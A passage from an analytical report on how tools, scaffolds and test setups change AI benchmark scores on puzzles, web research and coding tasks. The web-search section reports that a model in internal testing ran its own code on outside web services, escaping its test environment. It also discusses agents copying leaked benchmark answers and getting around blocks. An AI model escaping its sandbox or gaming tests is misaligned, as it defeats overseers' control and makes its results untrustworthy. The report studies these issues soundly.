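| Hanoi, Qwen 3 Thinking | 6 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Blocks, DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Blocks, DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 30 |
| Blocks, Qwen 3 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Blocks, Qwen 3 Thinking | 10 | 9 | 6 | 30 |

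With Python, all four models solved Tower of Hanoi in every run, up to 13 disks. Under the other conditions, none solved it with 9 or more. The comparison between Python and the models' own code comes closest to isolating the effect of execution, because the model writes down a procedure in both cases. The prompts also differed, but wording is unlikely to explain a change from no successes to 60 out of 60 at the three largest sizes. Codex had shown the same weakness on word problems when it had to work out the output of its own programs.

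The scratchpad was supposed to remove the output limit, but it made little difference on Tower of Hanoi, which agrees with the test on Gemini. On Blocks World it more than doubled R1's score, so dividing the work and keeping notes probably helped with that puzzle.

Reasoning training made a larger difference on Blocks World when the models could use Python. Without tools, the reasoning model R1 solved only two more runs than the ordinary model V3, but with Python it solved 24 more. A tester who looked only at the scores without tools would have concluded that the two models were about equally capable. Python made V3 worse on small puzzles, where it solved four out of five three-block puzzles without a program and only one with a program.

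With Python, each model's Blocks World score was the same at every size. A correct program usually works for 13 blocks as well as for 3, so the test now measured whether a model could write one correct program rather than whether it could keep track of a long series of moves.

The uplift from Python therefore depends on which puzzle sizes the tester picks, just as it depends on the size of the numbers in GSM-Hard. Python adds nothing to R1's Tower of Hanoi score at 3 disks, but it adds 100 percentage points at 9. The average over Song and colleagues' six sizes is 50 points, and a test with more large puzzles would have given a higher average. A threshold based on a score from such a test has to specify the puzzle sizes as well as the tools.

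### Two results to treat with caution

On River Crossing, only R1 gained from Python. It solved four out of five runs at every size, or 24 of 30 in total, compared with 1 of 30 without tools. But Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes. If so, 16 of the 24 successes were on unsolvable puzzles, with 7, 9, 11 or 13 pairs and a boat for three.

Perhaps the boat was larger than the paper says, the checker accepted illegal moves, or the marking counted a correct report that no solution exists as a success. The successes with three and five pairs are possible, but they depend on the same checker. Until someone repeats the experiment, these figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how much an interpreter helps with River Crossing.

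No model solved Checker Jumping at any of the sizes tested, with or without Python. Song and colleagues conclude that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach even with tools. That would be surprising here, because three checkers of each color can be arranged on the board in only 140 ways, and a short program could search them all instantly. GPT-4o had already written search programs of this kind for River Crossing. The models may have failed to write one for Checker Jumping, but a fault in the prompt or the marking could also explain the zero scores.

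### Remembering the algorithm

Shojaee and colleagues say they didn't allow tools because programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem. They compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students have to integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the students understand the method.

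This is a good objection to treating the Hanoi scores with Python as evidence of reasoning. Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise for beginning programmers, so a perfect score could come entirely from memory. The objection also applies to Lawsen's test with 15 disks. The Blocks World results are harder to attribute to memory, because V3 and the ordinary Qwen 3 usually failed to produce a working program while their reasoning versions always succeeded. To separate memory from reasoning, a tester would need puzzles with new rules, for which no published program exists.

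But the exam analogy also raises a problem for Apple's own conclusion. In one experiment, the researchers put the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. One would expect this if the models already knew the algorithm. Their difficulty was following it for hundreds of moves, and a student who makes one slip in a long calculation may still understand the method.

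To answer this point, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. However, the algorithm they provided tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck. The model still has to do the whole search, so the experiment is a weak test of whether it can follow instructions.

Someone worried about misuse has little reason to care whether the program came from memory. The source matters more if the score is used to predict how the model will do on unfamiliar tasks, because a remembered program for Tower of Hanoi won't help with those.

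### What a tool adds in theory

All these models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the problem is. In a single pass, a transformer with limited numerical precision can therefore do only what a circuit of fixed depth can do, and theorists believe that many step-by-step calculations need more depth.

Chain of thought gets around this limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result and read it back. Each token allows another pass through the layers. If the number of tokens can grow as a polynomial in the size of the problem, a suitable transformer can in principle solve anything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results are about what some set of weights could compute, which may be far more than training teaches a model. Chain of thought also doesn't shorten the answer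 itself, so a list of 2ⁿ − 1 moves still takes at least that many tokens.

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, try to prove that tools remove a limit of text-only models. They start from a model's *support*, the set of outputs it has some chance of producing. Under the theory they build on, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can make outputs in this set more or less likely but can't add new ones. They argue that a deterministic tool, one that always returns the same result for the same input, strictly enlarges the set, because the text can then contain results that the model couldn't have produced by itself.

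A language model usually gives every string of tokens at least a tiny probability, so the claim is only meaningful if very unlikely outputs count as impossible. By that standard it is plausible, because a model has practically no chance of guessing a million correct moves in a row but can easily write a program that prints them.

Lin and Xu also argue that even if a model could solve a problem in text, the solution may not fit in its token budget. With 64,000 tokens, a model can list the moves for at most 12 disks. If it can use Python, the same budget is enough for any number of disks that the computer has time for, though 64 disks would take more than 580 years at a billion moves per second.

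The advantage holds only if testers leave Python's work out of the budget and the scaffold takes the answer straight from Python, as it did for Song and colleagues. If the model had to copy out all the moves, it would run into the output limit again.

A larger set of possible outputs also doesn't guarantee a higher score, because the model still has to use the tool well, and errors from failed calls can mislead it. *PruneTIR* (2026) describes a way to reduce this harm by pruning tool calls while the model works. The theory is best read as a statement about the model and tool together. It gives a reason to expect large gains on tasks with short programs and long outputs, but a regulator can't use it to predict how often a particular model will achieve them.

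### Later models

The next generation of models also collapsed on larger puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., April 2026) tested six reasoning models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy often dropped by more than 50% beyond a certain size. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

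Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb, since real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. But the formula they use for compounding errors predicts a sudden drop on Tower of Hanoi even for a model that follows the correct algorithm with an occasional slip. The failure to transfer between puzzles is better evidence for this conclusion.

All six models date from 2025, so these results may understate what the best models can now do without tools. In the arithmetic test from October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got every product of two 20-digit numbers right. Long multiplication of that size takes 400 single-digit products plus the additions, which is more steps than the 255 moves needed for 8 disks. It would be surprising if such models still failed at 8 disks, although a model that multiplies reliably could be less reliable at tracking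 disks.

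## Hard questions answered with web search

A Python interpreter only runs code the model writes, but a search engine can supply facts the model never learned, which changes what a question tests. If a model is asked which enzyme a rarely used drug blocks, it has to recall the answer or work it out from what it learned in training. With search, it has to choose search terms, pick pages from a list of links and short extracts, judge which ones to trust, and combine their information.

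WebGPT was an early system of this kind, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to search and read the web through a text-only browser and to support its answers with references. Later research agents go through many rounds of searching and reading. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested one that averaged 6 to 16 turns per question, depending on the benchmark.

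### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. Its designers wanted questions that even specialists find hard and that a quick web search won't answer. AI companies often publish two scores on it, one without tools and one with them.

In the following table, the figures for xAI's Grok 4 come from Wang and colleagues. Those for DeepSeek's model come from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which takes them from DeepSeek's model card. Those for Claude Mythos Preview are Anthropic's, as reproduced on a web page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*. The last column is the uplift divided by the percentage of questions the model missed without tools.

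| Model | Tools allowed | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Uplift (points) | Share of misses recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | Web access | 25.4 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Web search, page fetching, code execution, tool calls from code | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 (2026) | Not stated | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 | 30% |

The uplift shrank from Grok 4 to Mythos Preview but was largest for DeepSeek's model, the newest of the three, so there is no steady trend over time. As with arithmetic, tools have fewer errors to fix when the model is better. With tools, Grok 4 and Mythos Preview recovered about the same share of the questions they had missed without them.

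Scores without tools have risen a great deal. OpenAI's Deep Research agent scored 26.6% with web search in February 2025, according to Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*. Mythos Preview scored more than twice that without tools.

Tools also narrowed the gap between the two 2026 models, reducing Mythos Preview's lead over DeepSeek's model from 14.1 points to 4.7. A capability threshold of 50% would have separated the two models when they were tested without tools, but not with them.

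The same thing happened on Chartography, a test of reading unusual charts, where the tools were code libraries and an image cropper. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that tools raised Opus 5's score from 29.6% to 83.0%, Fable 5's from 36.6% to 84.2%, and Fable 5.1's from 42.6% to 86.2%. The gain fell from 53 points to 44 as the score without tools rose, and most of the difference between the models disappeared.

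Anthropic has changed its test conditions for Humanity's Last Exam between models, which makes the trend in its scores hard to interpret. Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens, and the scaffold condensed the model's working text every 50,000 tokens. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a limit of 1 million tokens with no condensing. The models are also given search and code execution together, so these scores can't be used to work out how much of the uplift comes from each.

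### GAIA in different scaffolds

GAIA is a set of about 450 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason through several steps. It has three levels of difficulty, and the answers to 165 questions are public. A bare model can't open the files or pages that many questions depend on, so it is more useful to compare scaffolds with each other.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, runs models in various scaffolds on shared benchmarks. Its page on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* lists a GAIA score of 74.55% in the project's own general-purpose scaffold and 30.91% in Open Deep Research, a scaffold designed for web research. The lower-scoring run cost more, at $452 compared with $178.

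The 44-point gap is unlikely to be bad luck, because a similar gap appeared with a high reasoning setting. The model scored 70.91% with the first scaffold and, again, 30.91% with the second, according to the project's page on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*. The model and the second scaffold may have worked badly together. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that scaffolds can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is.

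But Open Deep Research did not lower every model's score. On the project's *GAIA Benchmark* page, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort scored 54.55% in the general-purpose scaffold and 55.76% in Open Deep Research. Sonnet 4.5 therefore looks 20 points better than o4-mini in the general-purpose scaffold and 25 points worse in Open Deep Research.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison and registered the hypotheses before collecting any data. Five models attempted 139 questions from the two easier levels, three times each, in three scaffolds:

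- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using tools in a single loop.
- **Planner-Actor-Rater:** one role breaks up the task, another carries out the parts, and a third reviews progress.
- **Planner-then-executor:** the model writes a plan without tools, then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, leaving out runs that hit a software fault on Anthropic's side.

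| Gap in percentage points | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold held for the Claude models at Level 1. At Level 2, the strongest of them had the largest gap of all, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater. The prediction that planning first would help most on questions with documents to read also failed, although only 16 questions had such documents.

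The 28-point gap probably overstates how much the scaffold's structure helped Opus. It leaves out the runs affected by the fault, which were mainly runs with the two planning scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, but that understates the scaffold's effect, since the fault was unrelated to the scaffold. Still, leaving them out could make the planning scaffolds look too good, because the fault came from fetching web pages and may have affected harder questions more often.

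ReAct also used a full browser instead of the search tool and had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had the same tools and helped Opus by similar amounts, so most of the gap is between ReAct and the other two, where both tools and structure changed. Gemini provides a cleaner comparison. With the same tools, it scored 86.0% at Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with Planner-Actor-Rater, although the margins of error overlap.

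Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to check whether a score is fragile. This takes little effort, and the Sonnet 4.5 result shows how misleading a score from a single scaffold can be.

Some of the highest GAIA scores come from systems that combine several models. Steel.dev's list of results includes an 88.37% entry from Lenovo that uses GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic reports that ten copies of Opus 5 working as a team scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, which was 3.1 points above the best single copy.

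### When a search turns up the answers

Researchers usually publish their benchmarks online, often with the answers. An agent searching the web may therefore find the question it was given along with the answer, a problem known as *search-time contamination*. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, where agents found the published answers in the dataset or in a paper.

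Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of exposure. The search results may link to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, a page may contain the question without its answer, or a page may contain both the question and its answer. In their main experiment, they ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open research agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions with web search on and off, and had another language model check the retrieved pages for answers.

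| Benchmark | Search off (%) | Search on (%) | Uplift (points) | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.3 | 34 of 1,273 |
| MMLU, medical | 92.0 | 94.9 | 2.9 | 42 of 544 |
| Medbullets | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 | 9 of 298 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 14.9 | 507 of 2,089 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 12.2 | 23 of 2,450 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical | 15.4 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 3 of 149 |

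On the two hardest benchmarks, most of the gain must have come from something other than copying leaked answers. Even if every detected leak turned a wrong response into a right one, leaks would explain only 1 of the 12 points gained on MedXpertQA and 2 of the 9 on Humanity's Last Exam. The automatic check missed about one in six leaks in a human-labelled sample, so the share that leaks could explain may be slightly higher.

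On MedMCQA, however, the agent found leaked answers to almost a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those questions right. The leaks account for about 5 points of the 15-point gain if the agent would otherwise have done as well on those questions as it did on the whole set without search, and for more if those questions were harder than average.

Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. This seems to be the difference on Humanity's Last Exam between the agent's score on all questions (24.8%) and its score on those where the search results contained no suspicious links (20.8%). But the three leaked answers can explain at most half of that difference. By the same comparison, contamination would have lowered the score on MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, because the agent scored higher (90.2%) on the questions without suspicious links. The comparison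 assumes that both groups of questions are equally hard, which they evidently were not. The team could have avoided this assumption by blocking the leaking sites and running the test again, but did not.

An agent can also find many leaked answers and gain little if it can already answer most of the questions without search. On 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer in 60 cases, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

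Restricting the search to reputable sources doesn't always keep leaked answers out. Valyu, a research agent that seems to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on MedQA, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the test. It also has another Claude model review the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the agent took it from a source about the exam. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also restricted the agent to fetching addresses that had already appeared in its search results or on pages it had read. In internal testing, a model that could fetch any address had been able to run its own code on public web services, outside the test environment, and make unrestricted web requests from there.

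Marking such answers wrong is stricter than blocking the source, because the agent might have solved the question without the leak. If testers had applied this rule to Gemini's 60 exposed answers, its MedQA score would have fallen to about 40%, far below the 97% it scored without search. The rule will distort scores less on Humanity's Last Exam if few transcripts contain leaks, but blocking the source and repeating the question would be fairer.

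### Whether a found answer shows capability

Wang and colleagues argue that a benchmark question is invalid once the agent has retrieved the answer to it. A copied answer, like a remembered program for Tower of Hanoi, won't help with new questions. The agent does seem to have copied answers. On MedQA, its current answer was right 8% of the time before it found a leak and 90% of the time on the next turn, although the 8% also counts turns where it had not yet given an answer.

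On the other hand, search tools are meant to find existing answers. A doctor checking a dose has no reason to prefer that the agent derive it from first principles, and it doesn't matter to someone assessing misuse whether the agent found dangerous instructions or wrote them.

This is a good reason to credit an agent for facts it finds in textbooks, papers and databases, but not for answer keys, which are online only because someone wrote a test. A doctor with an unusual patient has no answer key, and neither does someone trying to build a new kind of weapon. A tester assessing what an agent can do with the web should therefore leave the ordinary web open and block copies of the test. If the agent gets around the block, its answer is weak evidence of its medical ability, but the tester should still record how it did so, because some safety evaluations measure the ability to evade restrictions.

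## Coding agents: one model in several scaffolds

A coding agent changes a piece of software, and testers score the result by running it. Companies and volunteers have built many scaffolds for coding agents and tried them with the same models. They found differences in score between scaffolds ranging from nothing measurable to almost 48 percentage points.

### What happens on a SWE-bench task

SWE-bench takes its tasks from faults that users reported in open-source software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the model receives a project's code and a description of one fault, and has to find the cause and change the code. Suppose the fault is that a calendar program rejects 29 February. A run might go like this:

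1. The testing software copies the project, as it was before anyone repaired it, into an isolated environment.
2. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the fault report.
3. The model asks to search the code for "February". The scaffold runs the search and returns the results, which it may shorten.
4. The model opens the right file and changes a line, using either an editing tool or ordinary typed commands.
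5. The model runs the calendar program to see whether it now accepts the date. Some scaffolds insist on a check like this, and others leave it to the model.
6. The model submits its repair, or the scaffold stops it at a limit on turns, time or tokens.
7. The testing software records the changed lines as a *patch* and runs tests on the repaired project.

The model decides where to look and what to change, while the scaffold controls what the model has to work with, including how much of a long output and of its own earlier work it can see. One of the simplest scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python that let the model type commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, can also start *subagents*, which are additional copies of the model that search the code or plan the next steps.

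### Comparisons with large gaps

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 tasks in several programming languages, in a standard scaffold called SEAL. In Claude Code it solved 55.4%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The six best models on that leaderboard were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard scaffold. Changing the scaffold raised Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points, about twice that gap.

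The Holistic Agent Leaderboard shows wider gaps between scaffolds. For its first report, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, they compared SWE-agent, a scaffold designed to repair code, with a general-purpose scaffold that has the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. The widest gaps that Zhang, Xu and colleagues list from the leaderboard are 34 points for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 (68% and 34%) and GPT-5 (46% and 12%), and nearly 48 points for o4-mini.

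With Sonnet 4.5, the general-purpose scaffold beat a specialised one by 44 points on GAIA, so it isn't simply a bad scaffold. It was usually cheaper to run than the specialised scaffolds, and lower spending may explain part of its poor results on code.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, made the largest controlled comparison. They ran three models in seven general-purpose scaffolds on 350 repair tasks in eight programming languages. Every run had the same task prompt, a one-hour limit and no internet access. The table gives the average of three runs.

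| % solved | Qwen 3.6-flash | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 62.8 | 73.1 | 81.7 |
| OpenClaw | 60.9 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| ZeroClaw | 58.3 | 69.7 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 56.8 | 69.1 | 76.5 |
| nanobot | 52.5 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 45.1 | 65.7 | 74.9 |
| GenericAgent | 38.5 | 62.9 | 71.5 |
| Best minus worst | 24.3 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

The same model's score varied by up to 24 points depending on the scaffold, and switching models within a scaffold changed the score by 18 to 33 points. The three models ranked in the same order in every scaffold, so a buyer would have picked the same one each time.

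Much of the spread comes from GenericAgent and Meta-Harness, which in this experiment is a modified GenericAgent. Without those two rows, the gaps shrink to 10.3, 4.4 and 5.6 points. GenericAgent also cost only a fifth to two fifths as much as Hermes Agent, so its low scores partly reflect a different trade-off between price and success.

Hermes Agent also did well in *WildClawBench* (2026), a test of long tasks that go beyond coding, where it was the best scaffold for three of four models. One of them, MiMo V2 Pro, had an 18-point difference between its scores in Hermes Agent and Claude Code.

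### Which parts of a scaffold help

Comparing whole scaffolds can't show which part caused the difference in scores. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from mini-SWE-agent and adds one component at a time. It uses ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from scratch. The agent can run the original program to see how it behaves, and the score depends on how many tests the new version passes.

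| Change in score (points) | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Shortening of earlier text | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All components together | +7.4 | +6.2 |
| OpenCode, a complete product | +8.8 | +7.3 |
| Claude Code | +9.5 | +7.6 |

The starting scores were 42.9 for Qwen and 45.1 for DeepSeek. Adding a to-do list brought small gains, but adding general-purpose subagents lowered both scores even though they made many more tool calls, so extra activity helped only when it suited the task. With all components, the agent used only 16% more input text with Qwen and 7% more with DeepSeek, so a larger token budget probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

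The scores may have improved partly because the added components helped the agent examine the original programs more effectively. When it had to rebuild the data tool jq in mini-SWE-agent, it ran the original 133 times without covering its main functions, and its own version passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On another task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent started writing too soon, after running the original only 3 times, and passed 62% of the tests. With all the components, it ran the original 45 times and passed 75%.

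In both cases the model could write much better code than its score in the simple scaffold suggested. But the most useful subagents did tasks closely suited to ProgramBench, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, so they would probably help less on other tests.

### Comparisons with small gaps

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, where an agent uses a command line to repair, build or configure software.

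| | Solved, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Solved, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000–37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,000–843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000–1,547,000 |

The scores for each model were within 8 points of each other, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved. Vats and Golev quote a similar result from the developers of Terminal-Bench, in which Opus 4.5's scores in two scaffolds differed by 5.7 points and its input tokens differed by a factor of 65.

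The true difference in token use may be much smaller than 40-fold. That figure implies that Goose used about 13,500 tokens per task over an average of 18 turns, or 750 per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that normally has to resend its instructions and the conversation each turn. Vats and Golev took Goose's total from a different field than the other two scaffolds' totals, and they list differences in token accounting as one possible cause of the gap.

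The scaffolds also failed in different ways, with both models. Goose tended to stop when it was stuck. OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or used up its turns. OpenCode never submitted a wrong solution but often ran out of time. These differences could matter more than a few points of accuracy to someone supervising the agent.

### METR's comparison of time horizons

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has a particular reason to care about scaffolds. It publishes each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, however long the model takes. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which can be written as

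p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR measures most models in two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the same kind of simple loop that Starace tested on GAIA. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Sceptics asked whether these scaffolds understate what models can do in commercial products built for software work. So in February 2026 METR compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct with Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe with GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

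METR used the *bootstrap* to judge whether a difference could be due to luck. This method draws many new sets of results at random from the real ones, so that some results appear more than once in a set and others not at all, and recalculates both horizons for each set. The share of sets in which each scaffold has the longer horizon shows how much the outcome depends on the particular results in the sample.

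Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the draws, almost the same as a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe usually won, but not often enough to rule out chance by the usual standards.

The products might have needed more tokens than METR's own scaffolds. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million. When METR plotted the score against token use, counting unfinished runs as failures, Claude Code's score had not clearly levelled off. METR then repeated the Claude Code test with 32 million tokens, four times the original budget. The horizon barely changed, so the original budget probably wasn't limiting Claude Code's performance.

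Other features of the test did favour METR's scaffolds slightly. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with the better of its two scaffolds for that model. METR also ran Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version intended for Codex. Both products are also mostly meant for people who check on the agent as it works, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more when there was no user to reply.

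### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is not real, because small tests can miss large effects. Vats and Golev's widest gap was 8 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 18 points. One of their tables also lists fewer solved tasks than the main results, and by that count the gap would be 10 points. METR's percentages show which scaffold tended to win, but not how large the difference could be.

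Faults in the scaffold produce some of the largest score gaps. Zheng and colleagues first ran OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 in a basic setup where the model had to write its patch out as text, and it solved 19.3% of tasks. When the model could edit the files and the testing software made the patch, it solved 71.2%. A patch must give line numbers and surrounding text exactly, and 69.1% of the patches in the basic setup were unusable. About 62% of the usable patches fixed the bug, although they may have been for easier tasks. The low score therefore mostly measured how well the model could write patches as text.

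METR found a smaller fault of this kind in its own scoring code, which had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. It noticed this by reading transcripts of tasks where the products had done unusually badly, and then rescored those runs. In the runs that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

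Faults in the test environment can also raise scores. Zheng and colleagues found that many of their environments still contained the project's later history, including the official repair, so an agent could look it up much as a web-search agent finds a leaked answer. After they removed this history, Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8 points, Kimi 2.6's by 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. Opus 4.7, the strongest model, may have lost the most because it was best at finding the answers, but each score comes from a single run.

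The computer an agent runs on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly prevented crashes and made no clear difference to the score. Beyond that, they let the agent use approaches that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

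Publication bias probably makes the typical scaffold effect look larger than it is. Zhang, Xu and colleagues list eight examples of the effect of changing scaffolds, and all eight are improvements. Many come from people who had just built the better scaffold, and developers have little reason to write about a new scaffold that makes no difference. METR's result is valuable partly because METR was checking its own scaffolds and reported that the alternatives were no better.

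Some scaffolds were also tuned on the tasks used to test them. Meta-Harness automatically rewrites a scaffold to raise its score. Zheng and colleagues used it to improve GenericAgent on the same 350 tasks they then used to measure the result. The method's inventors had also used one set of tasks for both purposes in their own experiments. GenericAgent's score rose by between 2.8 and 6.6 points, but nobody knows how much of that gain would carry over to new tasks.

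Real differences between scaffolds remain after allowing for these problems. Established scaffolds that give a model a command line and a reasonable budget often score within about 10 points of each other. Larger gaps tend to appear when one scaffold has a fault or is a poor fit for the task or the model.

### Whether better models depend less on the scaffold

Scaffolds affect the scores of strong models too, although Epoch AI concluded in its review of benchmarking that they matter more for weaker ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

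The public scores that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified seem to show a much steeper decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% in SWE-agent and 53.6% in another scaffold, PatchPilot, a range of 20 points. Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands. Anthropic reported 80.9% in its own scaffold, which makes the range about 4 points. (The survey's range for Opus starts lower, at 73.2%, but that score belongs to the older Opus 4.)

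Most of the apparent narrowing, however, depends on one early result that probably used a different version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The score of 33.6% comes from a run in June 2024, and the survey's other entries for the model, where they specify a version, used one from that October. Without the June run, scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 49.0% to 53.6%, a spread of 4.6 points, which is about the same as for Opus 4.5.

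Hu and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing the same pairs of scaffolds on successive models. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands' advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4. In their own tests on 300 SWE-bench Pro tasks, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. With DeepSeek's models, OpenCode's advantage was very small for the weakest, larger for the middle ones, and only 0.6 points for the strongest.

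The pattern reversed on ProgramBench and on GitTaskBench, a set of open-ended tasks in which an agent must work out how to use existing code. Only the stronger models consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that a complicated scaffold helps only models that can make use of it. Fixing a bug usually means changing a few places in a few files, and developers may have trained recent models specifically for this work, which would reduce the need for help from a scaffold.

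Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows no sign that the problem is disappearing. Guo and colleagues found 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, and the median gap between a model's best and worst score was 13.6 points. Some of the largest gaps belonged to strong models:

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7 (Terminus 2) | 78.4 (SageAgent) | 13.7 |
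| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 (Claude Code) | 76.4 (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4 (Gemini CLI) | 80.2 (TongAgents) | 20.8 |

These are public entries from different teams, so versions and settings may differ. Practice on the test may also have raised the score for Opus 4.6 in Meta-Harness, but another scaffold reached 74.7%, which still leaves a gap of 16.7 points. The lowest scores for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from their own developers' products, although Claude Code had been the better choice for Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. Testers therefore can't assume that a developer's product will show the most its model can do.

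### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

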